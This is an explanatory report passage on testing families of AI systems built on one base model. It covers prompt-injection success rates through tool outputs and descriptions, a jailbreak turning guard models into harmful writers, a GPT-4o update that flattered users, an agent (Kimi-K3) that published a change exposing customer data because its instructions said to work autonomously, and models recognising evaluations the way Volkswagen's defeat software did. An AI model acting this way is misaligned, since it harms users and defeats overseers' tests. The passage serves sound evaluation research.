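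Sakib and colleagues saw a strong version of this effect in three models on the banking tasks. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 18.1% of the time through tool outputs and 51.1% through tool descriptions. A filter that withheld some tools from the model cut both figures to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the models completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%. The maker of a high-risk system has more reason to accept that loss than the maker of a meeting summariser, so high-risk systems are likely to be better protected, and testing them can miss a weakness that remains in the rest of the family. Repeating the user's request, a defence that interfered less with ordinary tasks, cut the success rate through tool outputs to 10.4%, but attacks through descriptions still succeeded 54.6% of the time. This defence would have hidden the weakness only from testers who used tool outputs, the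 usual channel.

A filter may also do better in tests than in use. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The model with the highest overall accuracy was right on 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones, possibly because the public prompts were in its training data. If the investigators use well-known hidden sentences, the filter may catch nearly all of them but miss the ones an attacker would write.

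The best remedy is to test each high-risk system with its filter on and again with it off, leaving its instructions and tools unchanged. The first test measures how the product behaves, but the second gives much better evidence about the family. If the operator won't switch the filter off, the filter's logs can help, since every harmful output it blocked is a failure of the underlying model.

Switching off the filter also creates something close to a physical worst case, because a system should fail at least as often without its filter as with it. But there are exceptions. Young found a jailbreak that made two guard models write harmful content themselves instead of blocking it.

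### Weighting by the chance of being tested

Investigators can correct for targeted selection if they also test a random sample of the other systems. Suppose they test all ten high-risk systems and six of the other 30, chosen at random. A system's *inclusion probability* is the probability, fixed before sampling, that the investigators choose it. It is 1 for each high-risk system and 6/30, or 0.2, for each of the others.

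The standard method, the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator* from 1952, divides each result by its inclusion probability and adds them up:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the tested systems, where yᵢ is 1 if system i has the defect and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is its inclusion probability, the chance that it was drawn for testing. A low-risk system with a probability of 0.2 counts five times, for itself and four systems that weren't drawn. The method is right on average because each defective system adds 1/πᵢ to the total with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise, an average of exactly 1.

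If three of the ten high-risk systems have the defect and so does one of the six others, the estimate is:

3/1 + 1/0.2 = 3 + 5 = 8

So an estimated eight of the 40 systems are defective. The estimate would be 12 if the investigators applied the high-risk rate to the whole family. Pooling the 16 tests would also give too high an estimate, because high-risk systems make up most of the sample but only a quarter of the family. Four defects in 16 tests is a rate of 25%, or ten of the 40 systems.

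The same correction works for test inputs. If 60% of the test documents are in Portuguese but only 6% of real ones are, each failure on a Portuguese document should count as a tenth of a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes reweighting existing test results this way, so that each class of test case counts according to how often it is expected to occur in use.

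### How far to trust an estimate of eight

More than half of the estimate comes from a single system. The estimate would be 3 if the draw had missed that system, and 13 if the draw had included one more defective system. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 4.5 systems.

Even if eight is right, so that five of the 30 lower-risk systems have the defect, a draw of six would find exactly one of them only 45% of the time, none 30% of the time and two 21% of the time. Under the 5% rule used earlier for random samples, the investigators can exclude 17 or more defective systems among the 30, but not 16. The family's total could therefore be anything from 4, the number they found, to 19.

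That range includes 12. If nine of the 30 were defective, six drawn at random would still include at most one defective system about 40% of the time, so the test is very weak evidence against the higher figure. Eight is preferable because it doesn't depend on assuming that low-risk systems are defective as often as high-risk ones.

In a Penn State example, three farms together produce 42 units of wheat. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate averages exactly 42 over every possible sample of two draws, but individual estimates vary widely, from about 17 to 55.

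Very unequal inclusion probabilities make the estimate vary more. If a low-risk system with an inclusion probability of 0.02 was tested and found defective, it would count as 50 defective systems in a family of 40. Zong, Zhu and Zou (2019) suggest raising every probability below a chosen threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the same system would count as ten. The estimate is then slightly biased but varies much less.

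The uncertainty matters less when estimating damage. Suppose a defect does $1 million of damage in a high-risk system and $20,000 in any other. The estimated total is $3 million from the high-risk systems plus five times $20,000 from the others, or $3.1 million. Even if 16 of the 30 lower-risk systems were defective, the total would be only $3.32 million. Testing every high-risk system and a few of the rest is therefore a good way to estimate damage, but it gives only a rough idea of how many systems have the defect.

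### Unknown and zero probabilities

The method needs each system's true probability of being in the sample, which investigators know only if they used a random draw and recorded how it worked. If they chose systems informally, they can try to estimate these probabilities afterwards, but this may correct only part of the bias.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from AI testing. Researchers measured how faithful a model's written reasoning was, using only the questions the model answered correctly. The resulting score was higher than the true figure for all questions, 50.7%. Weighting by an estimated probability of selection lowered the score only to 56.4%, removing 23% of the gap. A more flexible estimate of the probabilities removed 34%. Both estimates used only one recorded feature of each question, the number of steps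 the researchers could alter, so they couldn't correct for anything else that affected selection.

Weighting can't make up for systems that had no chance of selection, because the sum includes only tested systems, and none of those represents them. In the original plan, the investigators tested only the ten high-risk systems, so the other 30 had an inclusion probability of zero. The formula would give a total of three, which is correct for the ten but leaves out the rest. To infer anything about the untested systems, the investigators need a further assumption, such as that the defect is in the base model and every system inherits it.

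The same limit applies to inputs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a targeted search for situations in which an AI agent fails. The search gives an unbiased estimate only if every situation that could cause a failure in real use has some chance of being selected. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple way to guarantee this: testers may concentrate on any tasks they like, provided that a fixed share of the tests comes from the ordinary mix of use. If that share is a fifth, no result gets more than five times the weight it would have if all the tests came from ordinary use.

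Li and colleagues use the weights to set an upper limit on the probability that the next task will reveal a new kind of failure. Testers can check the limit after every trial and stop once it is low enough. The proof covers targeted testing, but the experiments drew tasks evenly, so they don't show how well the weighted version works. When a cheap AI judge labels most of the results, every real failure must also have some chance of being checked against a reliable label. Otherwise, if the judge always missed one kind of failure, no amount of testing would reveal it.

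Some companies may refuse access. Suppose five of the 30 lower-risk systems are off limits, and the investigators draw their six from the remaining 25. Each of those 25 has an inclusion probability of 0.24, so one defect among the six counts as about 4.2 systems. Adding the three high-risk defects gives an estimate of about 7.2 for the 35 accessible systems. The estimate for the whole family is then between 7.2 and 12.2, depending on how many of the five have the defect, before allowing for sampling error. If the investigators assume that the five are like the other 25, the estimate returns to eight. That assumption may be too generous, because a company that suspects a defect has a good reason to refuse access.

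## How updates and fine-tuning weaken earlier results

An estimate that eight of the 40 systems are defective describes those systems on the day of the tests. By the time the investigators publish it, the developer may have retrained the model, and several operators may have changed their instructions or tools. *Version drift* is the growing difference between the versions tested and the versions in use. How much it matters depends on which part changed and whether the earlier conclusion relied on that part.

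### One update to ChatGPT

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

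OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came to be released. Most of the pre-release tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

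OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. A March test for flattery would have produced a result for "GPT-4o" that was wrong by the end of April. The result would have applied again after OpenAI rolled the model back to the version tested.

OpenAI describes this update only for ChatGPT. But if the developer in the example replaced the model behind all 40 systems in the same way, every operator would get the new behaviour within a day or two, regardless of the results in their systems' test reports.

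### What can change after a test

Replacing a model's weights while keeping its name is the most serious change, because any earlier conclusion about the model's behaviour may no longer hold. When one operator fine-tunes the model, only the weights in that operator's copy change.

Compression usually means *quantization*, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. A 4-bit weight can take 16 values and a 2-bit weight only four. There is little evidence on how this affects safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 experiments suggesting that 2-bit models were easier to misuse than 4-bit or 8-bit ones. Mild compression may change little, but a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 for the original model is weak evidence that the compressed copy stays within the same limit.

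New instructions and tools can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its weights. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that write and run code, each with up to five scaffolds. The benchmark has 212 tasks that tempt the model into a harmful action, such as leaking a password, and each has a harmless twin that requires similar work. They ran every task and twin four times. They scored a model's safety on a task only if it had completed the twin all four times, and counted the task as compromised if any of its four runs caused harm.

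GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in a simple scaffold called Mini-SWE-agent and on 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. It was equally capable in both, completing 96.2% of the twins in each. The scaffolds also differed in settings such as how randomly the model picks its words, so their tools and instructions may not explain the whole gap.

Instructions seem to be part of the reason models go ahead without asking. Codex tells the model to keep going until it has solved the problem. In one run, another model, Kimi-K3, noticed that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking, and published the change. In a second run with the same instructions, it stopped.

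| Change | Earlier clean results that mostly survive | Clean results that lapse |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | Separate tests of filters and tools that stayed the same | Anything about the model's behaviour |
| Fine-tuning by one operator | Results for the original model and other operators' systems | Results for that operator's system |
| Compression | Rough failure rates, if the compression is mild | Tight limits on rare failures |
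| New instructions or filter | Results for the bare model | Failure rates for the whole product |
| New tools | Results for a product that doesn't use the new tool | Any claim that covers text arriving through the tool |

A finding that a defect exists is more likely to hold after an update than a clean result is, because fine-tuning often leaves a defect in the shared weights intact. Investigators should therefore presume that a known defect remains until someone has retested the updated model on the inputs that triggered it, but they shouldn't presume that a clean result still holds.

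### Harmless data can make a model less safe

Companies usually fine-tune on data with nothing harmful in it. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two widely used sets of about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers. They then gave the models 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning on either dataset substantially raised the share of these requests that each model fulfilled.

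The researchers repeated each fine-tuning run five times with different seeds. The Meta model varied the most, fulfilling 73% of the harmful requests after one run and 82% after another, a difference of about 40 requests. An operator who repeats last month's fine-tuning on the same data can't assume that the earlier safety score still applies.

When Fraser and colleagues trained the Meta model on its own answers to the same questions, it lost much less of its safety. New content in the data therefore seems to do more damage than fine-tuning itself.

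Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, fine-tuned five models on four harmless tasks and found that attacks succeeded more often afterwards, by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The results varied widely, even for a single base model. On one benchmark, attacks on Qwen3-1.7B succeeded 34.0% of the time before fine-tuning, 41.9% after training on whether one sentence follows from another, and 61.5% after training on whether film reviews are positive. GLM-4-9B became safer on all three benchmarks after learning to sort news stories. So among the 40 systems, a test of one fine-tuned copy is poor evidence about how much safety another copy lost.

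### Measuring capability alongside safety

Some apparent losses of safety are measurement errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets. They tracked the models' answers to 1,840 safety questions and, where answers could be checked, their accuracy on the new tasks. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as before, another was safer, and only the smallest had become less safe on average.

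Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter began to answer harmful requests that way too. The AI judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these answers unsafe, though a single letter gives no help with a harmful request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that a judge of harmfulness and a judge of refusals could lead to different conclusions about the same fine-tuned models. This may be one reason their results look milder than those of Fraser and colleagues, who counted fulfilled requests.

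The opposite error is to mistake incompetence for safety. For example, an agent may avoid installing malicious software only because it can't install any software. The twin tasks in V3AST-Bench guard against this error. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, reliably completed only 52% to 68% of them, depending on the scaffold, so avoiding harm on the remaining tasks would have been little evidence that it was safe.

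A retest after an update should therefore include ordinary tasks as well as attacks, and somebody should read a sample of the answers. The investigators should also keep the old prompts and the old judge. If they change the judge when the operator changes the model, they can't tell which change affected the score.

### Fine-tuned models that the public can download

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, started from about 2,700 models that people had derived from four small open models and shared on Hugging Face. In their main tests, which cover two of those families, they compared the answers of 11 derivatives with those of the original instruction-following models on 15 benchmarks.

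On a 100-point safety scale, three of the 11 models lost more than 5 points, two gained more than 5, and six changed by less than that. A Qwen model had the largest gain, 18.5 points, but it also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, scoring 29.7 points worse on that measure. An operator who saw only the safety score would have thought the model had improved.

The makers' descriptions did not predict the results well. A coding model lost 13.5 points, while one labelled "Abliterated", a term for models whose makers have tried to remove refusals, lost only 1.9. Han and Takahashi also measured how far each model's internal representation of refusal had moved from the original's. The size of this shift was only weakly related to the overall loss, and some models that had barely moved still got much worse. An investigator with the weights therefore still has to retest a model, even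 if its weights look similar to the original's.

Han and Takahashi chose well-documented and varied models, including some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe, so three in 11 isn't an estimate of the rate among all 2,700. Their result does show that a model built from a safe model's weights can still be unsafe.

Outsiders often can't tell what a model has inherited from other models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a *model card*, a page that describes the model, but developers rarely disclosed in a standard way which other models had shaped theirs, for instance by generating its training data. If one of those models turned out faulty, investigators might not know which others to retest.

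### When a new generation does better

Feng and colleagues compared successive generations of the same product lines. They used only combinations of task and scaffold in which both models had completed the task's harmless twin in all four runs.

| | Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations compared | 812 | 719 |
| Only the older model caused harm | 310 | 227 |
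| Only the newer model caused harm | 5 | 7 |
| Both caused harm | 388 | 176 |
| Neither caused harm | 109 | 309 |

The split of 310 to 5 can't be due to chance, and the newer Qwen model is clearly safer on this benchmark. But it still caused harm on 388 (56%) of the 698 combinations where the older model had. On those 388, the share of runs that ended in harm fell from 96.1% to 76.2%. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the equivalent share fell only from 93.6% to 89.0%, on 465 combinations. Improvement on other tasks doesn't help investigators if the defect they are worried about causes some of the remaining failures.

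The newer Qwen model may still have the weakness in the other 310. "No compromise" means four runs without harm, which at 95% confidence excludes only failure rates above about 53% (1 − 0.05^¼). A model that caused harm in one run out of five would still pass all four 41% of the time.

The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the improvement. While building the benchmark, Feng and colleagues tried each task on Qwen3.5-4B and generally aimed for tasks on which it caused harm. The benchmark therefore probably tests for many weaknesses of the Qwen3.5 generation and misses some that are new in Qwen3.8.

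The comparison also doesn't show that Qwen3.8 inherited any defects from Qwen3.5. The two models share a brand and a size, but Qwen3.8 may not have started from Qwen3.5's weights, and both may fail on a task simply because most models do. To show that a particular defect has gone, investigators would have to retest the inputs that triggered it, along with reworded versions, enough times to rule out the old failure rate. They should do this with the product's filter off.

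### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Investigators who have a model's weights can check whether the model has changed by computing a *checksum*, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anything in the file has changed. If they can use the model only through a commercial interface, they see just its answers, which vary even when the model stays the same, so they need a statistical test to decide whether the answers have changed more than usual.

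The repeated runs in V3AST-Bench give an idea of that variation. A model's overall rate of harm was steady across the four repetitions, with a standard deviation between 0.4 and about 1.2 percentage points, but individual results varied more. For Qwen3.8-27B, 209 of 977 combinations (21%) ended in harm in some runs and not in others. A single prompt that used to fail and now passes is therefore not evidence that the model was updated.

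A simple test uses the same prompts on two dates. It dates from 1947, when the psychologist Quinn McNemar published a way to compare paired yes-or-no results. Suppose the investigators give the hiring tool 300 documents with hidden sentences in March and the same 300 in June. They ignore every document with the same result both times. If nothing has changed, the others should be equally likely to have switched in either direction. If 12 documents went from pass to fail and two went the other way, the chance of a split at least that uneven is:

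2 × (91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013

The three numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways that 12, 13 or 14 of the 14 documents could have switched in one direction, and the factor of 2 allows for either direction. A result of 0.013 gives the investigators good reason to suspect an update.

This test needs documents on which the tool sometimes fails. If the tool passes all 300 documents on both dates, there are no switches to count. Documents on which it fails about half the time are the most useful. Suppose an update multiplies the odds of failure by 2.3 on every document. If the tool used to fail on a document half the time, it will now fail 70% of the time, and 100 answers before and after the update would usually reveal the change. But 100 answers would almost never reveal an increase from 1 failure in 10,000 to 2.3 in 10,000.

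Another test compares the wording of the answers instead of counting failures. The investigators collect 20 answers to each prompt in March and 20 in June, then measure how much more alike the answers are within a month than between months. They shuffle the month labels many times and repeat the calculation after each shuffle. If the real labels produce a bigger gap than nearly all the shuffled ones, something has changed. The test can detect a change even if the tool never fails, but it will also pick up a harmless change of tone.

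Repeated checks produce false alarms. With a 5% threshold and a check every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²). A threshold of 0.1% reduces it to about 5%. The investigators should also check from more than one account, because OpenAI tries candidate updates on a small number of users before a full release, so two customers may be using different models on the same day.

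Chang and colleagues showed in an experiment that the pattern of jailbreaks that work on a model can reveal a change of pretraining run. The pattern might not reveal an update like the one to GPT-4o, which involved only new post-training, because in the experiment, repeating the post-training with reordered examples barely changed it.

A positive result on any of these tests shows that the system has changed, but not whether it has become more dangerous. A negative result does not rule out a change that affects only rare inputs. The tests take few resources and can help evaluators decide when to retest the system, but these limits make them a poor substitute for retesting.

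### How quickly a result expires

Suppose each update has a 10% chance of changing the behaviour that the investigators tested. If the updates are independent, the probability that a result still applies after k updates is 0.9ᵏ. After six updates it is:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

At the pace of GPT-4o's major updates, six would take a little over a year.

The result may stop being useful for decisions well before that. In the earlier example, ten clean independent tests lowered the probability of a defect in the base model from 0.2 to 0.0002, and the investigators acted whenever it was above 0.05. Suppose a relevant change would return the probability to 0.2. It is then 0.038 after two updates and 0.054 after three. The investigators should act or test again after the third update, even though the old result still has a 73% chance of being valid.

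The independence assumption is doubtful. Without it, if each of the six updates has a 10% chance of mattering, the probability that none of them matters can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90. It is 0.90 if either all six matter or none does, and 0.40 if at most one can matter.

Updates from one developer probably resemble each other. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a 2% chance per update of changing the relevant behaviour, and the other half are careless, with an 18% chance. The average is still 10%, but the probability that a result survives is now 0.59 after six updates and 0.34 after 20, compared with 0.12 after 20 under independence. A long series of updates that leave the behaviour unchanged is some evidence that the developer is careful.

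The GPT-4o case suggests that the risk could instead grow with each update, because small changes can build up. OpenAI initially judged that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and rises by 5 percentage points with each update, as long as nothing has yet gone wrong. The probability that nothing goes wrong in six updates is then only 0.21.

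The 10% is only an illustration, and it looks too low for fine-tuning. Five of Han and Takahashi's 11 derivatives rose or fell by more than 5 points on safety. A developer could estimate a better figure by running the same tests on past versions of its models and counting how often the results changed.

Who makes the updates also matters. If the ten high-risk operators each make six independent updates, about five of the ten results should still be valid, with about a 0.2% chance that all ten are. If the updates all come from the base model's developer and affect every system alike, there is a 53% chance that all ten results are still valid and a 47% chance that none is. The expected number of valid results is the same in both cases, but in the second, evaluators can learn a great deal about the other nine systems from one well-chosen retest.

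### Carrying old results over to a new version

The US *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* cover both new vehicle models and changes to existing ones. Under 40 CFR 86.1839-01, a manufacturer may submit old data from a similar, already certified vehicle instead of testing a new one. It must first determine, using good engineering judgment, that the old data represent emissions at least as high as the new vehicle's for every applicable pollutant. For data on how emission controls age, the EPA may also ask for evidence that the new vehicle's catalyst runs no hotter than the old one's.

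A second rule, 40 CFR 86.1842-01, covers a "running change" to a vehicle already in production. The manufacturer must send the EPA a full description of the change before or when it makes it. It can start producing the changed vehicles at once if it concludes from an engineering evaluation, testing or both that they still meet the standards. The EPA can demand more tests, and the manufacturer then normally has 30 days to supply the results or withdraw the change. By using this procedure, the manufacturer also agrees to recall and repair, at its own expense, any vehicles that do not comply.

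The condition in the first rule suits AI systems, but few updates would meet it. An operator could carry over a clean result if it had only added a filter or removed a tool, because the earlier version was probably the worse case. It couldn't do so after fine-tuning the model. An engineer can estimate how fast a catalyst will age from its temperature, but nobody has a comparable measurement for a fine-tuned model, as Han and Takahashi's attempt with the representation of refusal shows.

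The rule on running changes would be easier to copy. Its most useful part is the notice requirement, since investigators can't decide whether to retest after an update they haven't heard about. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT. Withdrawing a change is much easier for an online model than for a car, if the developer has kept the previous version.

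### What should trigger a retest

A partial retest is enough when investigators know what changed and the change is outside the weights. After a new tool is added, they should try attacks through it and repeat a sample of the old tests, in case the tool has changed how the model handles everything else. After a new filter or new instructions, they should measure the whole product again but can keep their results for the bare model. A partial retest is also enough after mild compression. Investigators should repeat the tests the model narrowly passed, because a small shift would show there first.

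A full retest should follow any of these:

- the developer releases weights from new post-training or a new pretraining run;
- an operator fine-tunes its copy, in which case only that operator's system needs the full retest;
- monitoring detects a change that nobody can explain;
- a partial retest gives a clearly worse result than the original test;
- the number of smaller updates reaches a limit that the investigators set in advance, such as the three in the example.

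Retesting all ten high-risk systems after every update to the base model would be expensive. The investigators could first retest the bare model and two or three systems that differ as much as possible, including one from the low-risk group. If those give the same results as before on the attacks and the ordinary tasks, the investigators can leave the remaining systems until the next scheduled test. If any does worse, they should treat the old results for all 40 systems as out of date.

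## How investigators have gone from a few vehicles to a fleet

Like the investigators in the example, car regulators often have to judge a whole fleet from a few vehicles. US regulators publish many of their records, so outsiders can follow each step. The evidence in those records comes from tests, reports of cars in use, and inference about cars that nobody examined.

### Three diesel cars on the road

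The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars in ordinary driving. The researchers used portable equipment and drove the cars around San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco.

ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* gives results for three cars on five routes. One Volkswagen exceeded the US limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, by a factor of 15 to 35, and another exceeded it by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

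California's air regulator also ran the two Volkswagens through the official test cycle in its laboratory, and both passed despite their high emissions on the road. One car removed nitrogen oxides with a trap and the other with a catalyst that works with urea, so a fault in one kind of equipment couldn't easily explain both results. A shared cause, such as the cars' software, was more likely.

The third car was a BMW. In *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, Yacobucci (2015) takes its results as a sign that a diesel could meet the limit. But the BMW also had a high reading in the hills, and excess emissions on the road don't prove cheating. The ICCT had found other makers' diesels over the limit in real use, but when Yacobucci was writing, regulators had accused only Volkswagen of using software to cheat.

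Even if the researchers had drawn the two cars at random from all of Volkswagen's US diesels, two failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least about 22% of those diesels would fail (0.22 is roughly the square root of 0.05). Regulators had to find the cause before they could draw conclusions about the rest of the fleet.

### Why routine tests missed it

Manufacturers had to certify their cars before selling them and then test used ones under the programme that the EPA had introduced partly to check its own predictions. The EPA also tested a few dozen cars a year at its laboratory in Michigan, choosing some at random and others because of complaints or earlier data. According to Yacobucci, neither the manufacturers' tests of used cars nor the EPA's tests pointed to a problem.

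Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested and switched on emission controls that didn't operate in normal driving. Any affected car would have passed, so better sampling wouldn't have helped. European regulators, who relied more on government testing before sale, also missed it.

### From two cars to 590,000

The road results led the EPA and California's regulator to question Volkswagen. The company first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it. The EPA eventually found the code that sensed the test, and Volkswagen admitted installing it in nearly half a million US cars. On 18 September 2015 the EPA issued a notice of violation covering 2.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2015.

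EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes a second notice of violation, on 2 November, for 3.0-litre diesels from model years 2014 to 2016. Later that month, Volkswagen officials told the agency that every 3.0-litre diesel the company had sold in the US since 2009 had a defeat device. The final settlements covered about 590,000 vehicles, including Audis and Porsches.

To reach that number, regulators had to establish what the software did and which models had it, but they didn't need to road-test each model. Much of the information about which models had the software came from the company. The larger engines emitted up to nine times the limit and the smaller ones up to 40 times, so the size of the failure varied a good deal within one family.

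The repairs varied too. In May 2017 the EPA and California approved a modification for Passats from 2012 to 2014 with automatic gearboxes. In September they rejected Volkswagen's proposal for the manual version. If investigators find a common defect in the 40 AI systems, one repair may not work in all of them.

### When a model can recognise a test

If the software can recognise a test, that test may fail to detect the defect in any member of the family. All 590,000 cars would have passed the official cycle.

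Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that AI models, too, sometimes recognise evaluations. A model may still behave as it would in real use, so recognition alone doesn't invalidate a test. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and its ability to recognise tests comes from the base model, all 40 systems could pass for the same misleading reason.

It would be harder to prove that a language model detects tests than it was to prove that Volkswagen's cars did. Volkswagen's device was code that regulators could look for and the company could admit to. A language model could learn to tell tests from real use without its developer intending it, and the ability could be spread across weights that nobody can read like a program.

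More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would recognise them too. When a set of tests shares a blind spot, investigators learn more from one test of a different kind than from many repeats. Here, that would be a test the model couldn't distinguish from real use.

The ICCT study suggests looking for the problem by comparing the same system under test and in use. The investigators could sample the hiring tool's real work and check whether it fails more often there than on their test documents. They would need to investigate any gap further, since it can have other causes. For example, OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 was far too low mainly because the test environment differed from the product.

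A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for defeat devices. AI investigators could likewise keep some tests secret and vary them, though a model might still detect that an unfamiliar task is artificial.

### Three recalls of Waymo's cars

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, owns all the driverless taxis in its fleet. They run on the fifth or sixth generation of its automated driving system, and Waymo regularly updates their software. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo reported three recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety.

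The first case concerned school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus letting children on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it near students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation of an estimated 2,000 vehicles based on a media report of that incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

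That was a reasonable guess, because most cars that pass a school bus don't end up in the news. But it didn't show what had caused the incident or which cars had the fault.

In October 2025, Waymo's engineers used company records to investigate a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses. They traced one cause to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, so a car stopping for a school bus could wrongly register that it was in the way and drive on.

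The older feature caused this behaviour only after another part of the software changed, so a test that found no fault in July would have been a poor guide to what the cars did in late September.

The table shows how Waymo set the boundaries of each recall.

| | School buses | Standing water | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | December 2025 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
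| Generation | Fifth | Fifth and sixth | Fifth |
| Software or dates | Releases from 20 August 2025 until the one of 5 November | Systems from March 2022 until operating changes on 20 April 2026 | Systems from March 2022 to 19 May 2026 |
| Vehicles outside the recall | Those not capable of driverless operation | Those not capable of driverless operation | Those not capable of driverless freeway driving |

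The standing-water recall covered 3,791 vehicles but followed a single event. On 20 April 2026 an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and kept going. The sensors had worked, and the fault was in how the system responded to what they detected. A broken sensor might have affected only that car, but other cars with the same system could be expected to respond in the same way, so one well-understood event was enough to justify the recall.

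The third recall was based on more incidents. In April, Waymo reviewed six events in which its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

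This recall left out the sixth generation, but that doesn't show that those cars handle construction zones correctly. The only difference Waymo gives between the recalled vehicles and the others is that the recalled ones could drive on freeways without a driver. Someone would have to check sixth-generation cars for the same fault before Waymo allowed them to do this. Similarly, among the 40 AI systems, a product that can't open documents would fall outside a recall for hidden sentences until its operator added a document reader.

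Waymo estimated in all three reports that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. This is the share of cars with the faulty system, not the rate at which they failed. Most of the 3,871 cars in the third recall were not involved in any of the 13 entries that Waymo described. In the A320 case, only about a quarter of the US airplanes under the directive had the suspect computer in a configuration that might need work.

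### What happened after the updates

Waymo installed its school-bus update between 5 and 17 November 2025. It reported 12 citations linked to the fault to NHTSA, the last on 14 November, so some of the later ones may have involved cars that did not yet have the update. But violations continued after every car had received it.

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its stop arms out and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account is based on preliminary information in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, hasn't yet determined the cause.

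That incident may show a second way to produce the same dangerous behaviour, through a remote assistant who can give any car in the fleet a wrong answer. It doesn't show that the update failed to correct the error from August. Investigators who define a defect only by its cause can confirm that a repair worked while the behaviour they set out to stop continues.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo said in response that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

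The lack of citations is encouraging, but its value depends on how many stopped school buses the cars met and how reliably violations were recorded. The cars may have met fewer buses during the summer, when many schools close. Without a reliable count of those encounters, nobody can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on how often the cars still pass a stopped bus.

The construction-zone problem also came back after Waymo had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June 2026. In November, three of its cars entered an active closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo then temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

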